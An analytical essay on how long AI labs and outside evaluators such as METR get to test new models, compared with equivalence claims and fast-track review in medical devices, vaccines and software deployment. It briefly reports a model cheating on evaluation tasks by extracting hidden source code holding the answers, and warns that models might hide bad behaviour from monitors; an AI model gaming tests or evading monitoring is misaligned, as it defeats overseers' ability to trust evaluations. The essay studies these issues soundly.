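Public accounts of how long AI labs spend on safety tests start with GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released in March 2023, after about six months of work on its safety and behaviour. The next well-documented case is GPT-4o, released in May 2024. In the Washington Post article *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024) reported that the company had fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date. According to their sources, staff received invitations to the launch party before the tests had begun. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

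In April 2025, Criddle reported in the Financial Times (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*) that some testers had less than a week to test o3, OpenAI's upcoming model. A GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

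OpenAI's explanation deserves some weight, because GPT-4's testers were inventing many of their methods as they went along, while later testers could start with existing tests. The fall from six months to a few days overstates the loss of scrutiny. Still, the tester's remark about GPT-4 is the only detail in these reports that bears directly on what a short test would miss. If a capability takes two months to find, no one will find it in a week unless the methods have improved a great deal. But the remark comes from a single anonymous source, and neither report identifies a specific harm that a longer test of GPT-4o or o3 would have prevented.

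McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite both newspaper reports as evidence that evaluators often work under intense time pressure, which they say raises the risk of errors and misjudgements. That is a reasonable expectation, especially given the patent study. But the newspaper reports show only that staff were hurried, not how many errors resulted.

### Ten business days with a new model

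The record for 2026 is better because METR has published summaries of its own work. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave it access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model and receive its answers. METR could also read the model's visible reasoning. Three weeks later, it also had 10 business days with Opus 5.5.

METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic and on what it knew about earlier models and general trends. Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made one of its researchers available for an interview. METR supplemented this with a small amount of its own testing, which consisted of an open-ended research task, a set of conceptual arguments to assess, and a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

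Mythos 5.1 did much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 on the training contest, although METR thought Anthropic might have optimised the model for similar tasks. The model was still below expert level on the research task and the conceptual arguments, which need more judgement. In the summary that Anthropic reproduces in its system card, METR concluded, as it had for Mythos 5, that the model probably could not fully automate long research projects, but it expected the model to speed researchers up noticeably. METR did not try to estimate the size of the speedup or to verify whether the model stayed below any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

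For Opus 5.5, METR used five tasks and asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic from then on, and whether AI had already been doing so during the model's development. METR again did not assess compliance with Anthropic's thresholds. It also did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Anthropic reported that external testing was consistent with its own view that Opus 5.5 remained far from replacing its research staff.

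Ten days were enough for METR, an outside group, to place a new model roughly among its predecessors and give a hedged opinion on one kind of risk. The summaries are explicit that "tested by METR before release" does not mean METR certified the model as safe. Much of the evidence also came from the company under assessment. METR does not attribute this to the ten days, but an evaluator with little time will naturally rely more on what the developer can provide.

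METR's two assessments that autumn give some idea of what a longer review can add. On 23 September, METR recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2, based on API access and some information from Anthropic. It saw a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and thought full automation of AI research unlikely. Six weeks later it published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on far more internal information. This time METR estimated the size of the acceleration, which Mowshowitz gives as about 1.9 times, and potentially up to three.

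Anthropic had been looking for a sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI, and had reported in its September system cards that it saw none. The estimate of 1.9, with a range reaching to 3, leaves open whether that doubling has happened, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed. The deeper study covered the whole company rather than a single model, so it doesn't contradict the September one. METR said that even with the extra access, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

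### What evaluators do with extra days

Ten days is not especially short for the field. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

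With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, find the mistakes in them, adapt them and run them again. Elicitation consists mostly of this work. A short evaluation therefore mainly makes low scores less reliable, because evaluators need a second attempt to tell whether the model lacks an ability or a tool was broken. Charnock and colleagues add that hurried evaluators can also overestimate a danger, since they have no time to repeat a surprising result.

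The second week of a review is worth more than the first because some of the work takes the same time however long the review lasts. Suppose an outside team needs three days to connect its tools and two days to write its report, and each round of running the tests, reading what the model did and repairing what went wrong takes two days. The team can complete two full rounds in ten business days and seven in twenty, so halving the time removes more than two thirds of the chances to correct a mistake. These durations are invented, but the same pattern holds for any evaluation with fixed setup and reporting time.

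More computers speed up only part of the work. In one biology test of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked the model to predict whether modified virus shells would assemble correctly. It ran eight attempts under each of five conditions and allowed up to 24 hours for each attempt. The 40 attempts could take up to 960 hours of machine time, but a lab with enough hardware can run them all at once and finish within a day. If someone then discovers that the instructions were misleading, rerunning the attempts can take another day. Successive rounds can't run at the same time because each depends on what people learned from the last.

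Another of Anthropic's tests shows how much a score can depend on the time and material a model is given. The company asked models to design RNA sequences, normally within two hours. In a second version, it gave them 24 hours and eight graded reports from another model's earlier attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so testers who ran only the first version would have underestimated it. The result does not isolate the effect of time, because the model also had more material, and the extra time went to the model rather than the evaluators.

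There is no direct evidence of how access time itself affects what evaluators find. Nobody seems to have given one team ten days with a model and a comparable team thirty days with the same model, then compared their findings. Charnock and colleagues base their argument on current practice and on other industries, and it is persuasive mainly because the steps they describe plainly take time. We don't know how many dangerous capabilities evaluators have missed because they had too few days.

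Some evidence also accumulates only with use. Anthropic wrote that its alignment evidence for Mythos 5.1 was somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5, because its staff had used the newer model less than they had used Mythos 5 by the time of its August risk report. It did not think this changed its overall confidence much. It also warned that its measures of research acceleration lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent change. Anthropic is admitting that it knows less about each model when models follow one another more quickly, and adding testers or computers would not fully make up for this.

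Longer access burdens the lab, which has to assign staff to support the evaluators and protect its secrets, and may have to delay a release. Extra time also doesn't help with questions that the evaluators lack the means to answer. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour from the systems that monitor them. Ruling this out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary evaluation before release does not provide, and another month with the same API would not provide it either.

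### Time to think about the results

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how much work can remain after the tests have finished. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted these attempts as failures, as it normally does, it estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust, so it used other benchmark scores and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR does not state how long it had access or suggest that it ran out of time, but an evaluator who had to report the morning after the last test might have published the 11-hour estimate.

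Under the STREAM standard, labs should state how long they allowed for interpreting test results before deployment. McCaslin and colleagues drew up the standard, with advice from 23 experts, as a checklist of what labs should disclose about their tests for chemical and biological dangers. Labs should also report whether people disagreed about the interpretation, and what result would have proved the lab's conclusion wrong. The standard covers the quality of reporting and sets no minimum time, so a lab could satisfy the item on time by writing either "two days" or "four weeks". The standard is still useful because outsiders could compare the reported times, which they mostly cannot do at present.

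Rules on how much time evaluators must be given are vague. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with EU law, commits signatories to giving evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues complain that it does not explain what "appropriate" means in practice, and they propose three levels of access. The lowest, which allows little more than querying the model, might be enough for a minor update. The middle level would suit a significant jump in capability. They reserve the highest, which gives full access to the model's internal workings, for step changes and for cases where the release decision depends on the result.

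A clear minimum review period of, say, 20 business days would stop labs from giving reviewers only a weekend. That alone would not prevent the deadline from cutting off unresolved disagreements, which is where the drug studies found problems. The FDA can decline to approve a drug if it still has serious doubts at its deadline, but METR can only record its uncertainty, and the developer decides whether to wait.

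## Relying on tests of an earlier or similar product

A lab can save much of its review time by reusing the tests it ran on an older model. To justify this, it has to claim that the new version is equivalent to the old one. Companies routinely make such claims when they update products, usually with good reason, as when a car maker changes the paint and doesn't repeat its crash tests.

An equivalence claim assumes that the old version was adequately assessed, that the organisation knows how the new one differs, and that none of the differences affects the hazard in question. A change that has no effect on one hazard can seriously affect another. New paint makes no difference to how a car performs in a crash, but on a toy that small children chew, it may be the only change that matters.

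The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight, in June 1996. Its engineers had reused navigation software that had flown successfully on Ariane 4 for years. They knew that the new rocket would follow a different path, but they had not tested the navigation system on that path. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and less than a minute after launch one number grew too large for the space the software had reserved for it. The navigation computers shut down, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

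### Why flu vaccines can change every year

Influenza viruses change constantly, so twice a year the World Health Organization recommends which strains the next vaccines should contain. Manufacturers then have about six months to produce the doses. A trial of whether a vaccine prevents illness has to run during a flu season, so the results would come after the season the vaccine was made for. The FDA therefore lets a licensed manufacturer change the strains without a new efficacy trial.

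All three premises are well supported here. Hundreds of millions of people have had earlier versions of these vaccines over several decades. The manufacturer grows and purifies the new strain by the same process as the old one, puts the same amount of the virus's main surface protein into each dose, and tests every batch. Only one ingredient therefore changes, and scientists understand what it does. Researchers also measure the vaccine's performance every winter, so they should discover a serious mistake within months.

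Tests of earlier flu vaccines are better evidence that a new season's vaccine is safe than that it will be effective. In the US, the vaccine reduced the risk of illness by an estimated 19% in the winter of 2014–15, when one of the circulating strains had drifted away from the one in the vaccine. In better years the estimate has reached 60%.

Flu vaccines have occasionally had safety problems too. The American swine flu vaccine of 1976 caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, per 100,000 people vaccinated. In 2009 European regulators approved the pandemic vaccine Pandemrix partly on tests of a version made with a different flu strain, and researchers later linked Pandemrix to narcolepsy in children and teenagers. But both problems were so rare that a new trial with a few thousand participants would probably have missed them, and the manufacturers would have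 lost a season running it.

### Medical devices and their predicates

Most medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews go through the 510(k) process. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the company's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. The company usually does not need to run a clinical trial. The riskiest devices, such as heart valves, instead need premarket approval, which requires the company to show that the device itself is safe and effective.

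The trouble with 510(k) is that the FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparing it with an earlier predicate, and so on back through a chain. Some chains go back to devices that were on sale before the law took effect in 1976 and had never gone through this kind of review. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai, 2021) points out that such "daisy-chaining" quickly makes it hard to work out how a given device's equivalence was established.

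The public may be able to see little evidence about the products at the start of a chain. Surgical mesh, which supports weakened tissue, is an example. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two of them were on sale before 1976, so the FDA's website has no safety information about them. For six others, the FDA's database lacked the summary that the law requires. The summaries for the remaining three mention laboratory tests without details and contain no clinical data. FDA reviewers may have seen more than the public can, but a company that cites one of these meshes today would struggle to show outsiders the evidence for its claim.

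A series of comparisons can also be unreasonable as a whole even when each one is reasonable. A reviewer compares a new mesh with its immediate predicate and sees a slightly different weave. That predicate may have been made of a different material from its own predicate, which may in turn have been used in a different part of the body from an earlier mesh. Nobody has to compare the newest mesh with the oldest, though the two may differ in all three ways.

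### What the recall studies found

Two studies published together in the medical journal JAMA in January 2023 examined whether problems carry over from one device to the next in these chains. Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices Receiving 510(k) Clearance*, used a text-extraction program to find the predicates cited for 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, companies had recalled 4,007 of the devices (11.4%) for moderate or serious problems. If a device's predicates had three or more ongoing recalls in total, its chance of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher than if they had none. That is a large difference, but fewer than 1% of devices had such predicates, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 15.8 points.

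The same study found slightly fewer recalls among devices whose newest predicate was older, perhaps because an older predicate's faults have had time to emerge.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations Under the US Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) Pathway and Risk of Subsequent Recalls* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) examined 156 devices recalled between 2017 and 2021 under Class I, the category for faults that could cause serious injury or death. The study identified predicates for 127 of these devices, and 44% of the 127 had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Compared with matched controls, devices with such predicates had 6.4 times the risk of a later Class I recall.

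Neither study proves that the faults were inherited. Infusion pumps fail more often than bandages, and a new pump will usually cite older pumps, so a recalled device can have a recalled predicate even if its own fault is new. Matching reduces this problem but does not remove it. Even so, reviewers should reconsider whether a recalled predicate was safe enough to rely on. The FDA's rules do not automatically bar a company from citing a recalled device.

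*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that devices with premarket approval were 2.7 times as likely to be recalled as those cleared through 510(k), presumably because they are more dangerous to begin with. Devices cleared through 510(k) accounted for 97% of recall events, but they are also far more numerous. These figures therefore don't show that the 510(k) route produces worse devices than a full review. Serious recalls are also uncommon. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* found that companies recalled 197 of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared through 510(k), with only 11 of those recalls in Class I, the most serious category.

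Changes can also accumulate after a full review. A company that wants to modify a device with premarket approval files a supplement, and some devices have many. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* reports that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. Companies sometimes file supplements to fix known problems, which could explain part of the association. Device design was the most common root cause of the recalls and accounted for more than half of those in Class I.

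### Testing an earlier version of an AI model

An AI lab makes an equivalence claim whenever it tests one checkpoint of a model and releases another. For example, METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 by testing a snapshot that it calls "Model 3 Early" in its longer study of research at Anthropic. METR recorded its observations on 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released the model. It judged the snapshot mainly on one task, the contest to train a small language model quickly, together with Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.

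The name suggests that Anthropic kept training the model afterwards. If so, METR's findings apply to the released version only to the extent that the later training did not change the relevant abilities, and Anthropic is much better placed than METR or the public to know whether it did. Further training usually makes a model more capable, so tests of an early snapshot are more likely to understate a danger than to overstate it. METR stated the date and directed readers to its longer study for a fuller picture. But the title refers to a "predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2", and someone who saw only the title could easily assume that METR had tested the finished product.

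Snapshots of the same model can differ greatly. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger April 2026 version, which Anthropic gave to its partners. When METR tested Mythos 5 in June, it compared it with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, so the improvement it saw may be larger than the improvement over the partners' version.

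Labs can remedy this with fairly little effort by running the quick tests on several snapshots. Anthropic did this with its automated biology tests of Claude Opus 5 and reported the highest score on each test. For its tests of AI research ability, it used an earlier snapshot, which it judged to be representative of the final model. Running even two or three of those tests on both the snapshot and the final model would let readers check that judgement.

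### From Mythos 5 to Opus 5

The system card for Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, also draws conclusions about one model from another. On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5, which it had released six weeks earlier, and was less capable overall in this area. It therefore ran only automated tests, with no expert red teaming or uplift trials. It concluded that Opus 5 had not reached the higher of its two levels, and gave it the same protections as the previous Opus model.

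The automated tests did not show that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the virology questions with images, against 0.56 for Mythos 5, and it matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble. On the RNA design task, it did slightly better than Mythos 5 without examples, but slightly worse on most measures when given graded reports from earlier attempts.

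Anthropic relied instead on a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 produced all 30 designs. Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings. In one attempt, it gave up on telling the two proteins apart and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced no designs and gave no output for the last eight hours. Both times, it got stuck checking its own work.

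This is useful evidence, because an open-ended project resembles real weapons research more closely than a quiz does. But it consists of one run of Mythos 5 and two of an early snapshot of Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not repeated the experiment at scale. Later training might stop the model from getting stuck in loops, or a person working with it might interrupt them. The decision to skip the human exercises therefore depended partly on a weakness that those exercises would have been well suited to test.

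The argument about AI research has a different problem, which is that the earlier model may itself have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic found Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 and cleared it on the same two grounds: the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, and AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace. METR's own tests had been unable to put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. They presumably included Mythos 5, so Opus 5 may have been comparable to it and still over the threshold.

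Anthropic's case on alignment relied on two earlier assessments. The company rated the risk from Opus 5 as very low because the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and its behaviour was no more worrying. The Fable 5 assessment was itself an update of one that Anthropic had written for Mythos Preview. By 1 September, Anthropic had raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anyone relying on the July rating then needed to review it. Anthropic can do this through its periodic risk reports, which cover all its current models together.

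Much of the evidence on Opus 5 was new, however. Anthropic audited its behaviour, monitored its use by staff and tested its hacking skills directly. In one test, models had to exploit flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits, compared with 132 for Mythos 5. The claim that Opus 5 was less dangerous than its reference model is far better supported for hacking than for biology, because Anthropic measured this skill in both models and found a substantial gap.

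### Trends, questionnaires and surveys in place of tests

Labs also compare models using a single number that summarises many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, which Anthropic described as statistically indistinguishable. This doesn't show that the models are equally capable, because an imprecise comparison can miss a real difference. To show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one, drug researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check that the data rule out a difference that large.

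A rough version of that check is possible here. The 95% confidence intervals were 158.0 to 167.3 for Opus 5 and 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5, which imply standard errors of about 2.4 and 2.1. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(2.4² + 2.1²) ≈ 3.2

so the interval for the difference would be 0.8 ± 6.3, or from about 5 points below Mythos 5 to about 7 points above it. Anthropic sets Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, at 130 on this scale, so its best models gained about 31 points in two years. Seven points would be more than five months of progress at that rate. The errors are probably not independent, because the two models took many of the same benchmarks, and the true interval is likely to be narrower. Still, readers can't tell from "indistinguishable" whether the data exclude a difference that would matter.

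Another weakness of relying on trends instead of testing is that a steadily rising trend will eventually cross any fixed safety threshold, even if every new model performs as expected. Matching the trend is therefore reassuring only if the trend is still well below that threshold.

An evaluator can learn things from questionnaires and interviews that a week of testing would not show, such as how the developer's own staff use the model. The answers depend on what the developer has noticed and is willing to share. Staff surveys have the added problem that people judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that had used a staff survey as evidence about automated research. METR thought the survey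 revealed little about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because well-calibrated answers are generally hard to get. It found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

### How ten small steps add up

Suppose a lab runs a full study of one model with human experts. The model scores 40 on a quick test of dangerous skill, and the experts find it safe but think the real danger begins at around 55. The lab decides to treat a new version as equivalent to the last if it scores no more than 3 points higher, and each of the next ten versions scores 2 points higher than the one before.

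| Version | Score | Rise since previous version | Rise since the full study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 42 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 44 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | 2 | 10 |
| 8 | 56 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 60 | 2 | 20 |

Every version passes, and version 8 crosses the danger line without anyone having fully studied a model since version 0. If the lab instead compared each version with the last one that had a full study, version 2 would fail because it is 4 points above version 0. Version 2 would then get its own full study and become the new reference. The lab would fully study versions 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which is half the work of studying every version and includes the one that crosses the danger line.

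Scores do not capture everything that changes between versions. If each version also adds one feature, such as a longer memory or a new tool, the tenth has ten added features and 45 possible pairs of them. A lab that checks only the newest feature may never test how two older ones work together. The chain of comparisons can also fail when each judgement is careful. If every claim of equivalence has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

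Mowshowitz sees this pattern in Anthropic's biology assessments. After Mythos 5.2's results came out modestly better all round, he wrote, "The frog continues to boil." He doubted that the method would give advance warning of a step that made a model dangerous.

### When a "similarly safe" model needs less testing in Europe

A lab can guard against drift by writing down, before the next model exists, which future models its evidence will cover. Anthropic tried this in a 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the company's argument that its findings on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to later models within a stated scope. Device regulators sometimes go further and approve a plan for changes in advance.

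Labs that sign the EU's Code of Practice normally have to bring in independent outside evaluators, but a lab may skip them for a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment and had its risks judged acceptable. The lab must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

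The new model must then meet three conditions. The lab must not foresee a materially different way the harm could occur. The new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible error or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The lab must also not know of any difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

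These conditions closely match the premises of an equivalence claim and are stricter than a finding that two models are hard to tell apart. A model with Opus 5's biology results would be a borderline case if Mythos 5 were the reference, since the lab would have to argue that the higher scores were minor. The last condition is the weakest because it covers only known differences, and a lab that tests less will know of fewer. Accepting every model on the market before the Code appeared also repeats a flaw of the American device law, which accepted the devices of 1976 on similar terms.

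Under the Code, if a reference model loses its status, the lab has six months to find another suitable one or put the newer model through the requirements it had skipped. A lab can release several models in that time. Anthropic released at least four more in the five months after it released Mythos 5.

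## Sorting changes by risk and giving some a faster route

A lab that relies on equivalence has to make its case again for every new version. An organisation that makes hundreds of changes a month usually wants a general rule instead, so it sorts the changes by risk, sends the riskier ones to a full review and puts the rest on a fast track.

### A sorter that catches four hazards out of five

Suppose a company makes 100 changes a month, five of them hazardous, and its reviewers have time to examine 25. If they pick 25 at random, they will find an average of 1.25 hazardous changes, even if they never miss a hazard in a change they examine. The company then introduces a checklist or program that flags 20 changes, including four of the hazardous ones. The reviewers can examine all 20, so only one hazardous change a month gets through.

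Now AI tools triple the volume to 300 changes, 15 of them hazardous. An equally good sorter flags 60 changes and catches 12 hazards, so three get through even if the company hires enough reviewers. If it hires nobody, it has to set the sorter to flag only the 25 most suspicious changes, which might include nine of the hazards.

| | 100 changes | 300 changes, more reviewers | 300 changes, same reviewers |
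|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous changes | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Full reviews | 20 | 60 | 25 |
| Hazards found | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| Hazards missed | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The sorter is still far better than picking at random, which would now miss almost 14 hazards a month. But a sorter that was good enough before may miss too many hazards at the new volume. To get back to one missed hazard a month, the company would have to catch 14 out of 15, or 93% instead of 80%.

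These invented figures are close to real ones from Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, where about 5% of code changes cause incidents. Prime Video blocks all changes during big live events, even safe ones. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) trained a program to pick out risky changes for engineers to review, so that the others could go ahead. In tests on past changes, it caught 79% of the risky ones, and 93% of its warnings were correct. At those rates, engineers would review about four changes in every hundred.

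The more false alarms a sorter raises, the less work it saves. When the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify the changes directly, it caught almost as many risky ones (78%), but only 16% of its warnings were correct. Reviewers would have to examine about 25 of every hundred changes to find the same four risky ones. The study also casts doubt on the common rule that small changes need less review, because the number of lines changed was a poor guide to risk on its own. The complexity of the code was a much better guide.

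Every fast track assumes that someone can judge how risky a change is before the review meant to assess that risk. Prime Video could test this assumption because its engineers had traced past incidents to particular changes, which gave the program 149 examples of risky changes to learn from. An organisation guarding against a disaster that has never happened has no such record, so it has to rely on somebody's opinion about which kinds of change are dangerous.

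### Three designs for a faster route

The simplest design moves a case up the queue without changing what reviewers look for. The FDA does this with priority drugs. (Accelerated approval is different, because it lets a drug go on sale before the final evidence is in.) Moving a case up adds no review capacity. If each review takes two weeks and one case jumps ahead of five others, it finishes ten weeks sooner and each of the others finishes two weeks later.

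An exemption saves much more work because every change that fits a set description skips the full review. Its safety depends on that description, since nobody examines each change closely enough to notice one that should not be exempt.

An organisation can also approve a range of changes in advance. Reviewers examine a plan that sets out which changes the maker may introduce and which tests each one must pass. The maker can then introduce changes that pass their tests without asking again. Reviewers have to judge whether the planned tests would expose a bad change, instead of guessing each change's risk from its label.

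### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Many IT departments divide changes into three classes taken from ITIL, a widely used set of guidelines. A standard change, such as renewing a website's security certificate, is routine and low-risk, and staff follow a procedure the organisation has already approved. A normal change needs its own assessment and approval, often from a change advisory board, a committee that may meet once a week. An emergency change, such as a repair during an outage, gets quick approval from a few people, who complete the paperwork afterwards.

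The emergency route is open to abuse because a team with a deadline has a reason to call its change an emergency. People also make bad decisions in real emergencies, as Knight Capital's staff did when they removed the working code from seven servers. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends making the ordinary route fast and reliable enough to handle emergencies too.

That advice draws on the best-known research into change approval. For the 2018 book *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim compared teams under four approval arrangements. *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on the book, summarises the results. Where an outside manager or board had to approve every change, teams released less often and took longer to deliver changes and to restore service after a failure, yet their changes failed just as often as other teams' did. Teams that relied on peer review, or had no approval process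 at all, performed better. The tiered option, requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes, had no significant correlation with performance.

DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed formal approval from an outside board or a senior manager. The researchers again found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. They suggest that approvals slow teams down, so teams save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier, and their data fitted this explanation. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers, so some of the delay may come from confusion rather than the approval itself.

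The report (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) draws on six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals, but its findings are still correlations in survey answers. A company may set up an approval board because its systems are old and fragile, in which case the poor performance came first. A board might also prevent failures at a company that would otherwise have had more than average. The share of changes that fail also barely reflects rare disasters, because Knight's ruinous release would count as one failed change, the same as a broken button.

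The findings are a good reason to doubt that a distant committee makes routine changes safer. DORA points out that people so far from the work may not understand what a change will do. The findings are weaker evidence about specialists who run their own tests, as safety reviewers at a drug regulator or an AI lab are supposed to do. DORA also advises teams to identify high-risk changes early and look at them more closely.

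### Letting low-risk code skip human review at Meta

Meta introduced a tiered system after AI agents began producing more code than its reviewers could keep up with. Adams, Banga and colleagues report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for more than 80% of the increase. Reviewers got to a smaller share of changes within a day.

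The system, called RADAR, first scores each change for its likelihood of causing an incident. A language model then reads the code and sends the change to a person if it finds any sign of risk. The cut-off for the risk score depends on where the change came from. A change written by a person qualifies by default only if it ranks among the safest 5%. AI agents at Meta work from prepared sets of instructions for particular jobs, such as removing unused code. For instructions with a good record, the safest half of changes qualify, and for most others the safest fifth. A set of instructions must have gone 60 days without causing an incident, and Meta limits how many changes it can put through in a day.

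By the time the paper was written, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put through over 331,000. Those it put through caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes. Meanwhile, Meta had loosened one of the main cut-offs to admit the safest half of changes instead of the safest quarter.

The low incident rate is less impressive than it looks, because RADAR deliberately picks changes that seem safe. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would then cause 40% of the incidents, so their incident rate would be

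(0.4 / 0.9) / (0.6 / 0.1) ≈ 0.07

of the flagged changes' rate, or about one fourteenth, even if everyone reviewed both groups in the same way. The figures do show that Meta's sorter can find a large group of changes that rarely cause trouble. To find out what human review would have added, Meta could send a random sample of the fast-tracked changes to reviewers and count the faults they find.

The daily limits are a sensible precaution whatever such a sample would show. If the sorter misjudges one set of instructions, the limit caps the damage until the error shows up in the 60-day record.

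### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks worldwide. The update had gone through lighter checks than the company's software releases.

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a customer's computer for signs of attack. CrowdStrike puts each new version of the sensor through functional, stress and performance tests, followed by Microsoft's certification programme. Between versions, the company sends out small files that describe new attack patterns for the sensor to look for. It classes these files as configuration data, not code. A faster route for them made sense because customers are exposed to a new attack until the file describing it arrives.

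CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February 2024 the company gave its sensor a template for detecting a new type of attack. The template had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. During testing, the 21st field always contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The first few files CrowdStrike sent customers had the same wildcard and caused no trouble. The file of 19 July was the first with a specific pattern in the 21st field. The sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, and because it runs in the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed.

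The lighter route included a validation program that checked the new file, but the program also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike had stress-tested an earlier file made from the same template and did not repeat the test for the new one. In effect, it treated the two files as equivalent, but they differed in one field, and that field triggered the failure.

CrowdStrike had sorted its updates by whether they contained program code rather than by how much harm they could do. A file of attack patterns contains no code, but the sensor, a program with deep access to the computer, reads it and acts on it. Sorting by possible harm would have meant treating the pattern files much more like new versions of the sensor, since both could crash every customer's computer at once.

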